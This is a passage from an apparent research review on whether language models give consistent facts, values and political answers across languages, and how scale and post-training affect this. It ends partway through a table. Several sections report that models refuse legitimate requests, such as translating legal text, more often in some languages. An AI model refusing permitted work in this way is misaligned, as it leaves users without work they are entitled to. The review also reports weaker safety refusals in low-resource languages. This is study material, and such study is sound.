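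Costa and colleagues tested native speakers of Spanish and of English in both languages to check whether each language evoked the values of its own culture. The table shows the share who would push the man.

| Participants | Asked in Spanish | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers | 40% | 18% |

The effect depended on whether the language was foreign. If Spanish had evoked a culture more willing to sacrifice one person for the group, both rows would have been higher in Spanish. Random answers don't explain the effect either. In a version where the person only has to pull a switch, about 80% chose to save the five in both conditions, whereas random answers would have pulled the foreign-language figure towards 50%.

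Costa and colleagues suggested that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* found the same effect on moral judgment in three further studies, but weaker emotions did not explain it. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* extended the finding to regional languages.

These experiments compared different groups of people, and language models may not share whatever causes the effect in humans. Still, the results don't show that a bilingual person contains a separate speaker with different morals for each language, and answers that change with the language aren't enough to show this about a model either.

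A language with little training text may be the closest thing a model has to a foreign language. If a model's moral answers shifted in the same direction in Greek, Persian and Korean, despite the different cultures behind them, its weaker command of those languages would explain the shift better than its assuming a different speaker for each.

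## Do larger and newer models show smaller differences?

If differences between languages arise because models handle some languages poorly, larger and newer models should show smaller differences, since they handle most languages better. But if the differences come from opposing views in the training text, a more capable model may reproduce those views at least as faithfully.

The table lists the main comparisons, with the smaller or older model first. It includes coherence scores from *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering* (Campese and Lauriola), which tested 11 open models on factual questions in six languages. Coherence is the average similarity in meaning between a model's answers to rewordings and translations of the same question. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their commercial models, so for these "larger" means the more capable model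 in a company's range.

| Questions | Models | Measure | Result | Difference between languages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | BLOOM, 0.56 to 3 billion parameters | Average RankC | Up about 2 points | Slightly smaller | Qi and colleagues |
| Facts | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | Cross-lingual gap | 3.8, 6.0 points | No clear change | Piratla and colleagues |
| Facts | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro | Cross-lingual gap | 10.9, 8.8 points | No clear change | Piratla and colleagues |
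| Facts | Apertus, 8 and 70 billion | Coherence | 45.4, 51.6 | No clear change | Campese and Lauriola |
| Facts | Qwen3, 4, 14, 80 and 235 billion | Coherence | 43.1, 44.0, 49.1, 46.1 | Uneven | Campese and Lauriola |
| Values | Qwen 2.5, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion | Information from the language | 0.353, 0.238, 0.199, 0.276 bits | Uneven | Labat and colleagues |
| Values | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | Information from the language | 0.258, 0.187 bits | Smaller | Labat and colleagues |
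| Values | GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 | Standard deviation of topic scores | 4.2, 6.0 points | Larger, not significant | Forum test, March 2026 |
| Values | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Standard deviation of topic scores | 4.2, 6.9 points | Larger, not significant | Forum test, March 2026 |
| Politics | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus | Chinese answer more favourable to China | 68.8%, 88.2% | Larger | Waight and colleagues |
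| Politics | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Chinese answer more favourable to China | 72.6%, 84.0% | Larger | Waight and colleagues |

### More facts, but a similar loss

Qi and colleagues studied the BLOOM models, which are now mainly of historical interest. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 26% in a model with more than five times the parameters, while consistency barely changed. They cautioned that other models might behave differently, but suggested that inconsistency could persist at much larger sizes.

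Later models more often answer the same question correctly in two languages. On ECLEKTIC, which tests facts found in only one language's Wikipedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in both the source and target languages 35% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 40%, and Gemini 3 Flash about 53% (its source accuracy of 68.5% multiplied by its transfer score of 78%). These figures come from three studies with different judges, so only the broad trend is reliable.

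Much of this improvement comes from better factual recall overall. In the tests by Piratla and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was right 40.1% of the time in the source language and 36.3% in other languages. For GPT-5, the figures were 64.6% and 58.6%. Both models were therefore right in other languages about 91% as often as in the source language. This ratio was 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

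The gap did not clearly change in either model pair. The observed changes were about 2 points, in opposite directions. The standard deviation was about 2.5 points for accuracy in the source language and 0.8 points for accuracy in the other languages. If these errors are independent, the change in the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, which is larger than either observed change.

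Users of less common languages still benefit from larger models' extra knowledge. When facts from Hebrew articles were tested in Indonesian, or the reverse, GPT-5 was right in both languages 46.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.8% and Flash 29.1%.

Transfer doesn't improve steadily in the newest models either. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on knowledge in the source languages, but no higher on hardness-adjusted transfer.

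A model's coherence score can rise without the language mattering less. Apertus's overall score was 6.2 points higher at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, but its average score for rewordings within a single language also rose, from 51.7 to 58.0. The gap between the two scores roughly measures how much inconsistency changing the language adds, and it stayed at a little over 6 points. In two other families, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS, the gap grew by about one point.

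Across all 11 models, coherence correlated with size (0.42) and accuracy (0.39). Qwen3 was most accurate at 235 billion parameters but most coherent at 80 billion. AI models reworded and translated the questions. Campese and Lauriola manually checked samples only in English and Italian, so some of the variation between languages could come from the questions.

Gaber and colleagues tested the effect of size more cleanly because they controlled which facts appeared in which language. They used two copies of English with separate tokens, and making the model about twenty times larger still did not connect the two.

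### Shared features

Larger models may still represent more concepts in the same way across languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model by looking at features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The larger model shared more features between languages.

It is less clear that sharing across languages grows steadily with size. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of several models that make verbs agree with their subjects, and found that the similarity of these parts across languages did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Languages in which a model was equally accurate could also differ noticeably in how much they shared. These results don't contradict Anthropic's findings about concepts. Grammar is a narrow test, since languages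 mark agreement differently and some don't mark it at all.

Features shared across languages could help a model recall in Hebrew a fact it learned in Hindi, but wouldn't necessarily lead it to express the same opinions in both languages. A model could represent Crimea identically in Russian and Ukrainian and still associate it with different claims depending on the surrounding words.

### Steadier answers about values

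In Labat and colleagues' survey test, the largest Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models gave the steadiest answers. With the options merged into agree, neutral and disagree, average entropy was 1.09 bits for Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters and 0.84 at 70 billion. For the four Qwen 2.5 models, from smallest to largest, it was 1.06, 1.05, 1.15 and 0.86 bits.

Dividing the information from the language by these figures gives the rough share of a model's uncertainty that the language explains. In Llama, the share was 24% in the small model and 22% in the large one, so the large model's answers depended less on the language mainly because they varied less overall. In Qwen, the share fell from 33% to 23% and then 17%, but rose to 32% in the largest model. That model's answers varied least within each language, but the language explained nearly twice as large a share of its uncertainty as it did for the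 32-billion-parameter model.

In the forum test of sensitive topics, the larger GPT and Claude models varied more between languages than the smaller ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), and that *p*-value comes from comparing all four models, so it doesn't directly test the effect of size. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were also nearly uniform, which left little room for its answers to vary, and a model can look consistent simply because it avoids strong judgments.

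Other tests of judgment show no regular effect of size. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured whether models' forecasts were too optimistic or pessimistic in six languages. Among Anthropic's models, the bias varied least between languages in the mid-sized Sonnet (a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points), more in the larger Opus (0.89) and most in the smaller Haiku (1.16). *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that models accepted restrictions on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English and Spanish. Results within the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families followed no consistent pattern by size.

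*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories in different languages. The morals from two smaller models varied more between languages than people's did, probably because many of the models' morals were poor. Those from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 varied much less than people's. For one story, GPT-4o used the word for "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. A larger model can therefore show smaller differences both because it gives fewer poor answers and because it fails to reproduce some of the differences between human readers.

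Recent models still express different values in different languages in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, it found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Rigour here includes challenging assumptions and asking for evidence. Anthropic pooled the models when it compared languages, so these results don't show whether Opus 4.7 varies less across languages than the older Opus 4.6.

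### A stronger political lean, or a steadier one?

Differences increase most clearly with model size on Waight and colleagues' questions about China. However, their measure counts how often the answer in Chinese was more favourable, not by how much, so a small difference that appears every time scores higher than a large one that appears only sometimes.

Suppose each pair of answers has a difference in favourability that is normally distributed, with average *d* and standard deviation σ. The share of pairs in which the Chinese answer is more favourable is then

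$$\text{share} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 68.8% corresponds to *d*/σ = 0.49, and 88.2% to *d*/σ = 1.19. Claude 3 Opus may have leaned about 2.4 times as far as Claude 3 Sonnet. But the same increase would appear if the two models had the same average lean and the differences between Opus's answers varied only about 40% as much.

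The scoring could also have contributed. Claude 3 Opus judged the answers of both Claude models, including its own, and GPT-4o did the same for the GPT models. How often a model refused in each language also affected its score.

The lean persists in newer models, but it is unclear whether it is growing, because the *Model Audit* used different judges and left out refusals. Leaving out refusals affects some models more than others, since in the *Cross-National Audit* GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33.6%. Chupilkin's study of the war in Ukraine tested even newer models, but no older ones for comparison.

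Some political questions show the opposite pattern. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh how they would vote on proposals from Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%.

GPT-5.4 said yes to nearly half of the proposals, so its consistency didn't come from giving the same answer to everything. Grok's 83.3% is less impressive because Grok said yes to only 6% of the proposals in German and 17% in French. Mistral said yes to 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as no would reduce the Romansh figure to about 48%.

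Models may have learned fewer conflicting national accounts of Swiss referendums because the four languages share one country's political debates, although much of the German and French text online comes from other countries. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, likewise found very few significant differences in political opinion between five Western languages when they tested models of various sizes before training them towards a political side.

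Even between Western languages, the result can depend on the questions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found differences between English, Spanish and French in GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large, but the size and direction of those differences changed with the political test.

### Does scale sharpen disputed views?

These results suggest that scale improves access to facts but makes a model reproduce each language's disputed views more faithfully. Both effects could arise if larger models' answers vary less at random. The propositions of Piratla and colleagues imply that less random variation makes two languages agree more often only if they share a preferred answer. If a larger model's answers do vary less, the founding dates it gives in Hindi and Hebrew should match more often, and its answers about China should differ more reliably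 between Chinese and English, even if its underlying lean is no stronger.

The WALDO test, which gives the model articles to answer from, fits this interpretation. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the effect of the question's language on which article the model cited fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points when only one article had the fact, but rose from 45 to 70 points when the articles conflicted.

The results on values fit this reading less well. If each language had its own preferred answer, steadier models' answers should depend more on the language. Qwen 2.5 followed this pattern between 32 and 72 billion parameters, but Llama 3.1 became steadier and its answers depended less on the language. The Swiss results also show that strong models don't necessarily take different political positions in different languages. The reading is most plausible where the text in each language consistently supports a different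 side, as it may about the Chinese government, but it has little support as a general rule.

The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences between models. GPT-4o is a later generation than GPT-3.5, with different training data and post-training. In Resck and colleagues' test of everyday cultural questions, the larger models were more consistent, but the three models came from Alibaba, Meta and Google, so differences in training could explain this just as well. Comparing models within one open family reduces this problem, though developers may still train those models differently.

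Differences between models can easily hide an effect of size. In *OptimismBench*, the forecasting bias had a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points between models answering in the same language, but only 1.5 points between languages within a model. Didenko and colleagues report that switching from English to Russian in GYROval left the ranking of eleven models largely unchanged. A language can affect even models of the same generation in opposite ways, as it did with Claude and Gemini in Jeripity Venkata's test of personal advice.

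### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could reduce differences between languages because the models often reason in English. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) trained models to reason using several languages and found that they still mostly reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. Rewarding a model for reasoning in the question's language made it do so more often but lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems, especially in low-resource languages.

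A model that answers correctly in Chinese may have reasoned in English, so its score is weak evidence of how well it reasons in Chinese. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore measures the language of the reasoning and the language of the answer separately from accuracy.

Reasoning has not closed the gap on facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave the wrong founding year for Kreeda Bharti in Hebrew even with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek-R1, a model built to reason before answering, had the largest gap of the five models that Piratla and colleagues tested. A 32-billion-parameter version of R1 also had the lowest coherence of the 11 models that Campese and Lauriola tested. The models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't show that reasoning makes inconsistency worse. A model can't deduce a founding date, but reasoning might help it recall one if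 it wrote the organisation's name in Hindi script along the way.

Reasoning in English could make a model's answers to moral questions more alike across languages. In the study of Reddit and Chinese dilemmas described earlier, the language of the reasoning affected the verdicts about twice as much as the language of the story. A model that always reasoned in English would avoid the larger effect, but it might also apply the values found in English text to everyone.

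*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral reasoning was more alike across languages than their final judgments. The models used largely the same ethical frameworks in each language but appealed to different moral values. Their judgments generally matched human judgments best in English, even when the human judgments for each language were collected in that language. This suggests that some of the differences came from weaker performance outside English rather than a better grasp of local morals.

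A clean test would ask the same model the same questions with reasoning turned on and off, and would also vary the language of the reasoning. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes assigning the reasoning language at random, but it is only a protocol so far, and the study will measure accuracy and compute use, not values or political opinions.

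## Does alignment training remove the differences?

Comparing the same model before and after post-training can show how the training changes differences between languages. Finished assistants have all been post-trained, so comparing them with each other can't show this. Developers ordinarily design post-training to make a model helpful and safe. As a side effect, it could also make the model's answers match across languages if preferences the model learns in English carry over to other languages.

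### How English preferences could reach other languages

Preference training starts with pairs of replies to the same prompt. A person or another model picks the better reply in each pair, and developers use these choices to score new replies. They then adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of reply *y* to prompt *x*, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

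$$P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} P_{\text{before}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose a base model agrees with a statement 60% of the time in English and 40% in Czech. Wherever the scores favour disagreement, the margin is 4β, which divides the odds of agreement by about 55.

| Training | Agrees in English | Agrees in Czech |
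|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Favours disagreement in both languages | 3% | 1% |
| Favours neither answer | 60% | 40% |
| Favours disagreement in English only | 3% | 40% |

When training favours disagreement with a statement in both English and Czech, the model rejects it in both, but the cause of the difference between the languages remains. The odds of agreement are still 2.25 times as high in English as in Czech, although few users would notice. If the trained preference doesn't transfer to Czech, training makes the difference larger.

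In practice, alignment training covers a limited set of prompts, mostly in English, so its effect in Czech depends on how the network generalises. The early layers turn an English question into an internal state that represents its meaning, and training changes how later layers respond to that state. If the same question in Czech produces much the same state, the change should carry over. This is plausible because Anthropic found features that are used across several languages.

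The transfer can fail if the model's Czech is too weak for the question to produce that state, or if training has tied the preference to particular English words. English examples also don't show whether a preference should apply in Czech, so a rule that applies only in English would fit them as well as one that applies in both languages.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests often transfers only partly across languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 207 studies, reports that the rate of harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. Safety training may not account for all of the other 65%, because models also follow instructions less well in these languages, by about 20 percentage points, and a model that misunderstands a dangerous request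 may give a harmless answer by accident.

Training in more than one language seems to help. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani) used a dataset in 12 European languages to test whether refusal training in one language carries over to others. It found that multilingual training data improved safety.

Whether models refuse too much also depends on the language. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) asked models to translate sensitive legal text and changed only the language of the instruction. When the instruction was in the same language as the text, the odds of refusal were 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. At the higher ratio, a model that refused 20% of requests when the languages differed would refuse 39% when they matched.

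A shortage of training text can't explain every such difference. On the Swiss referendum questions, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that Gemini refused most often in German, Grok in French and Mistral in Romansh. German and French have plenty of text online, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals in the forum test came in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

### Base models and their tuned versions

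The appendices to Labat and colleagues' paper include opinion results for 14 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, tested on the first ten survey questions in eight languages. The table shows six of these pairs, with the base model's figure first. The figures differ slightly from the averages given earlier, which cover 24 questions.

| Model | Share of the most common answer | Information from the language (bits) | Information from the option order (bits) |
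|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6%, 62.7% | 0.015, 0.244 | 0.930, 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6%, 44.0% | 0.046, 0.324 | 0.654, 0.261 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40.0%, 55.8% | 0.071, 0.378 | 0.428, 0.241 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.7%, 42.3% | 0.244, 0.466 | 0.303, 0.253 |
| Mistral Nemo | 30.4%, 40.5% | 0.048, 0.235 | 0.677, 0.222 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.9%, 25.1% | 0.004, 0.086 | 1.203, 0.349 |

In all 14 pairs, the post-trained model answered more steadily and its answers depended less on the order of the options, but they depended more on the language. By this measure, post-training increased the differences between languages in these models.

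The base models' answers depended mostly on how the options were arranged, so their consistency across languages does not mean they held the same opinions in each one. A model that always picked the first option would give each answer equally often in French and in Czech, whatever it had learned from text in those languages. Post-training reduces this dependence, which makes any differences between the languages visible.

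Post-training could also strengthen a weak preference. Suppose a base model agrees with a statement 60% of the time in French and 40% in Czech, and the tuned model agrees 90% and 10% of the time. The preferred answer in each language stays the same, but the information the language gives about the answer rises from 0.03 to 0.53 bits. Training could also create a new difference, as in the English-only case above.

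The published averages can't distinguish between these possibilities, but language can matter before post-training. It contributed as much information in the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B as in the tuned Llama 3.1 70B. A more informative test would average a base model's probabilities over all 120 orders of the answer options, which should cancel most of the effect of position, and then compare its preferred answer in each language with the tuned model's.

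Another paired comparison suggests that post-training most easily changes preferences that were weak in the base model. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested in many languages whether models preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair. Gemma 4 31B got 14.5% of 121,305 pairs right before post-training and wrong afterwards, while 2.9% changed the other way. Most of the losses were on pairs where the base model's preference had been weak. Losses were also more common for rarer grammatical forms, at 37.4% for the dual (a form for exactly two things) compared with 11.7% for the third person.

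If opinions behave like grammar, post-training in English would most easily overturn a base model's weak leanings in other languages. Strong leanings, such as those learned from a large body of one-sided text, would be more likely to survive. This is a guess, since a preference for a correct verb ending may work differently from a political opinion.

### Does harmlessness training unite some answers?

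Labat and colleagues noticed that the tuned models agreed most, both with each other and across languages, on statements about discrimination and the environment. They suggest that training for harmlessness produced this agreement. Guidelines for the people who rate models' replies often define harm broadly, and an influential definition from OpenAI includes social harm to people and damage to the environment. Raters who follow such guidelines seldom have a reason to prefer one view of work or family duty over another, so training might leave those answers unchanged.

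This fits the equation above. Where the scores strongly favour one answer, the models end up giving it in every language, and where the scores favour neither, the differences between languages remain. But several statements don't follow this pattern. The table counts the most common answer from each of seven models in each of eight languages.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
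| When jobs are scarce, employers should put nationals before immigrants | 16 | 6 | 34 |
| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 12 | 17 | 27 |
| It is too difficult for someone like me to do much about the environment | 10 | 7 | 39 |
| Work is a duty towards society | 45 | 11 | 0 |

The first three statements divided the models, even though they concern discrimination or the environment. Llama 3.1 70B agreed in seven of the eight languages that employers should give nationals priority, while Qwen 2.5 72B disagreed in seven. No model in any language rejected the statement about work as a duty, although it should have been divisive.

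A narrower version of the suggestion could still be true. Whether claims are exaggerated is partly a factual question, and raters may regard a preference for national workers as an ordinary political position. But with only 24 questions, one can easily find a definition of harm that fits the results after seeing them.

Training a model to follow one value can also change its behaviour on others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studied these side effects across 66 values that developers aim for. The model's internal activity when applying the values predicted the side effects much better than written descriptions of the values did. Harmlessness training could therefore change answers about pollution without any examples on the subject, and topics such as "environment" or "family" may be a poor guide to which answers it changes.

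The agreement may also predate post-training. If writers in all eight languages mostly reject the idea that men have more right to jobs, a model could learn the same answer from each. Text in different languages has a lot in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared small models, each trained on a single language, and found that their internal representations of matching sentences became more similar with more training text. But two models can represent a statement similarly and still give different answers when asked whether they agree with it.

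The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no sign of such agreement. Its entropy hardly varied across the ten questions (a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, against 0.49 after tuning), so no statement stood out as settled. However, its answers depended on the order of the options, which could have hidden a consensus. A direct test would be to train one copy of a base model for helpfulness only and another for helpfulness and harmlessness, then compare them in all eight languages.

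### Hidden or removed?

Post-training can suppress an opinion without erasing it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. The pattern that separated partisan positions remained, but it no longer drove the model's output, and experiments that altered internal features confirmed this. Tam suggests that the same may hold for other values. If it holds for differences between languages, an assistant could sound neutral in both Russian and Ukrainian while keeping associations that an unusual prompt might bring out.

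A prompt can bring out values that an assistant doesn't express by default. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored how well models' answers fitted Arabic cultural norms. Adding one sentence to the prompt that asked for answers consistent with Arabic values raised GPT-5's score from 3.62 to 4.15 and Gemini 3.1's from 3.92 to 4.57, above every model specialised in Arabic.

On vice and prohibited conduct, GPT-5's score fell from 3.60 to 3.31 when the same sentence was added. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* attributes this to the model avoiding rulings that contradict liberal norms. That would fit training that is stronger on some topics than on others, but Gemini scored 4.30 in the same category, so the result depends on the developer's choices.

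### Flattened cultures

Training can also reduce differences by making a model give similar answers for every group. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, asked six post-trained models to answer World Values Survey questions as particular people, such as a Chinese female teacher. They then trained each model further on real survey answers from 14 countries and repeated the test with other respondents.

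For a question with *k* ordered options, the similarity of answers *a* and *b* is

$$s(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{k-1}$$

so answers 2 and 4 on a five-point scale have a similarity of 0.5. For unordered options, it is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it imitates. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers as people from different countries. Both appear here on a scale of 0 to 100.

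The extra training raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before the training and from 0.5 to 10.6 after it, compared with 37.9 among real respondents. The trained models gave the most popular human answer more often than people did, and used little more than one option per question, while people used 3.6.

Zhang and colleagues link this to neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. The alignment score also rewards flattening. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that answers in those proportions matches a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always answers A matches 60% of the time. With ordered options, the median is the safest answer, which may be why the models often moved to the middle of the scale.

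All the prompts were in English, and training on survey answers is not ordinary post-training, so the study doesn't show that assistants lose differences between languages in this way. But it suggests that a model's answers in Arabic and German could also match because it gives the majority's answer in every language.

A model's answers can vary between languages without preserving real cultural differences. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the differences between countries. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested ten models in 11 languages and found that the language affected their answers but did not overcome a systematic bias they shared.

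Preference data from more countries might help. *PLURAL* (2026) trains models on a global dataset of values and compares them with models trained on the preferences of 3,500 people in five countries. It measures success by how close the models come to national scores on nine cultural dimensions. This can show whether training erases differences between countries, but not whether it erases differences within them.

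### What developers aim for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends the models behind its products to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised this guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version also calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

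One set of values does not settle when answers should match across languages. Honesty requires the same founding date in Hindi and Hebrew, while faithfulness to a user's intent may justify recommending different snacks in Korean and English. A question about caring for parents is a hard case because the values could support either a uniform answer or one adapted to the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and giving little guidance in hard cases.

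A description of intended behaviour is also not evidence that training achieved it. One way to check is to measure behaviour in real conversations, as Anthropic's July 2026 analysis did for differences in Claude's values between languages. That analysis covers only finished assistants, so it can't show whether post-training narrowed or widened those differences.

### One assistant or several?

The most direct way to tell whether a model has one assistant character or one for each language is to train it in one language, such as English, to express a new value, then measure that value and related ones in another, such as Czech. If the model has a single character, the Czech answers should show the new value and the same side effects as the English ones. If each language has its own character, the Czech answers should not change.

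Partial transfer would be harder to interpret, because a model with a single character might express it less reliably in a language it knows poorly. The test would therefore need to measure the model's comprehension separately and include training in Czech and testing in English.

Existing results provide weaker evidence. Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed stable across roles and topics as well as languages, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This would be consistent with each model having one character that answers differently depending on the setting, but differences in pretraining data could also produce stable rankings.

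The Swiss referendums can test the opposite idea, that a model has a separate Swiss speaker for each language. If it does, its German and French answers should differ most on the proposals that divided German-speaking and French-speaking cantons. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found no significant relationship between the gap in the models' answers and the gap in the cantons' votes (a correlation of −0.23, *p* = 0.11). But the models could still have separate German and French speakers who know little about Swiss politics.

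## Can models be trained to agree, and does agreement make them right?

Several newer post-training methods directly train models to answer consistently across languages. They differ mainly in the target answer, which can be the correct answer, the model's own English answer, the answer it gives in most languages, or a blend of its answers in two languages. Agreement usually rises whichever target is used, but accuracy depends much more on the target.

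### Blending the answers of two languages

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduce direct consistency optimization (DCO). It needs translated questions with candidate answers, but not the information about which answers are correct. If *y* is an answer to question *x*, and *y*′ and *x*′ are their translations, training moves the model towards

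$$P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, P_{\text{before}}(y' \mid x')^{\beta}$$

where β sets how strongly the other language counts. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Canada and gives Ottawa 80% and Toronto 20% in English, but 40% and 60% in Swahili. With β = 1, the products are 0.32 and 0.12. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 73% for Ottawa and 27% for Toronto in both languages.

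In this example, the answer from the language in which the model was more confident prevailed, and it was right. This should happen often if models are less certain when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues measured the uncertainty of Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU, a translation of the MMLU test into 14 languages. The entropy of the model's answers averaged 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

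The table compares DCO with CALM, an earlier method in which the model answers each question in many languages and is trained to prefer the majority answer. It shows the change in points after training on 12 languages. Agreement is the average RankC score.

| Model | CALM: agreement | CALM: accuracy outside English | DCO: agreement | DCO: accuracy outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.2 | +4.1 | +10.6 | +9.6 |
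| Gemma 3 12B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.3 | −1.1 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +1.4 | −2.1 | +5.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −5.0 | +9.4 | +7.6 |

CALM made all five models more consistent but three of them less accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to languages in which a model is close to guessing, since votes from those languages can produce a wrong majority. They mention Swahili and Yoruba, but they left both out of this comparison, so any such votes must have come from languages the models handle better.

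A separate experiment with English and Swahili shows more clearly that agreement and accuracy do not always change together. Using a different value of β for each language lets the model's answers in one language stay nearly fixed while its answers in the other move towards them.

| Setting | Agreement (49.4 before training) | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
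| Swahili nearly fixed | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| English nearly fixed | 56.6 | About the same | +4.2 |

Someone who looked only at the consistency score would have chosen the setting that reduced accuracy by far the most.

DCO also affects questions outside its training set. After training on 390 questions about microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B was about 11 points more consistent on other subjects, and its accuracy on college mathematics in languages other than English rose by 12 points. Related work on reasoning found smaller benefits. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trained models to favour answers that recur across languages. Agreement rose greatly on school mathematics problems, while accuracy on three harder tests rose by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

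### Rewarding correct answers in every language

*PolyFact* compares DCO with three other methods on nearly 59,000 facts from Wikidata, each written as a multiple-choice question in 12 languages. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately. CM-Align uses the model's own English answers as the reference for the other languages.

The team's own method rewards correct answers and compares the rewards across languages. For each fact, the model makes eight attempts in each of the 12 languages. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns nothing, and a reply that matches none of the options loses half a point. Getting all 12 languages right earns a bonus point.

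The usual version of this training, called GRPO, compares attempts with others in the same language. If a model always answers a question correctly in French and incorrectly in Bengali, every attempt within a language earns the same reward, so the comparison provides no training signal. Pooling the languages compares the Bengali attempts with the better French ones. Pooled training therefore concentrates on facts that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others.

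Both models in the comparison have 7 billion parameters. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English text, while Qwen-2.5 is stronger in other languages. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy in the nine larger languages, the share of facts for which the model gave the same answer in all 12 languages, and accuracy on a separate test where the model recalled facts without answer options.

| Model and method | Multiple-choice accuracy | Same right answer in all 12 | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Recall without options |
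|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, unchanged | 46.7% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 25.9% |
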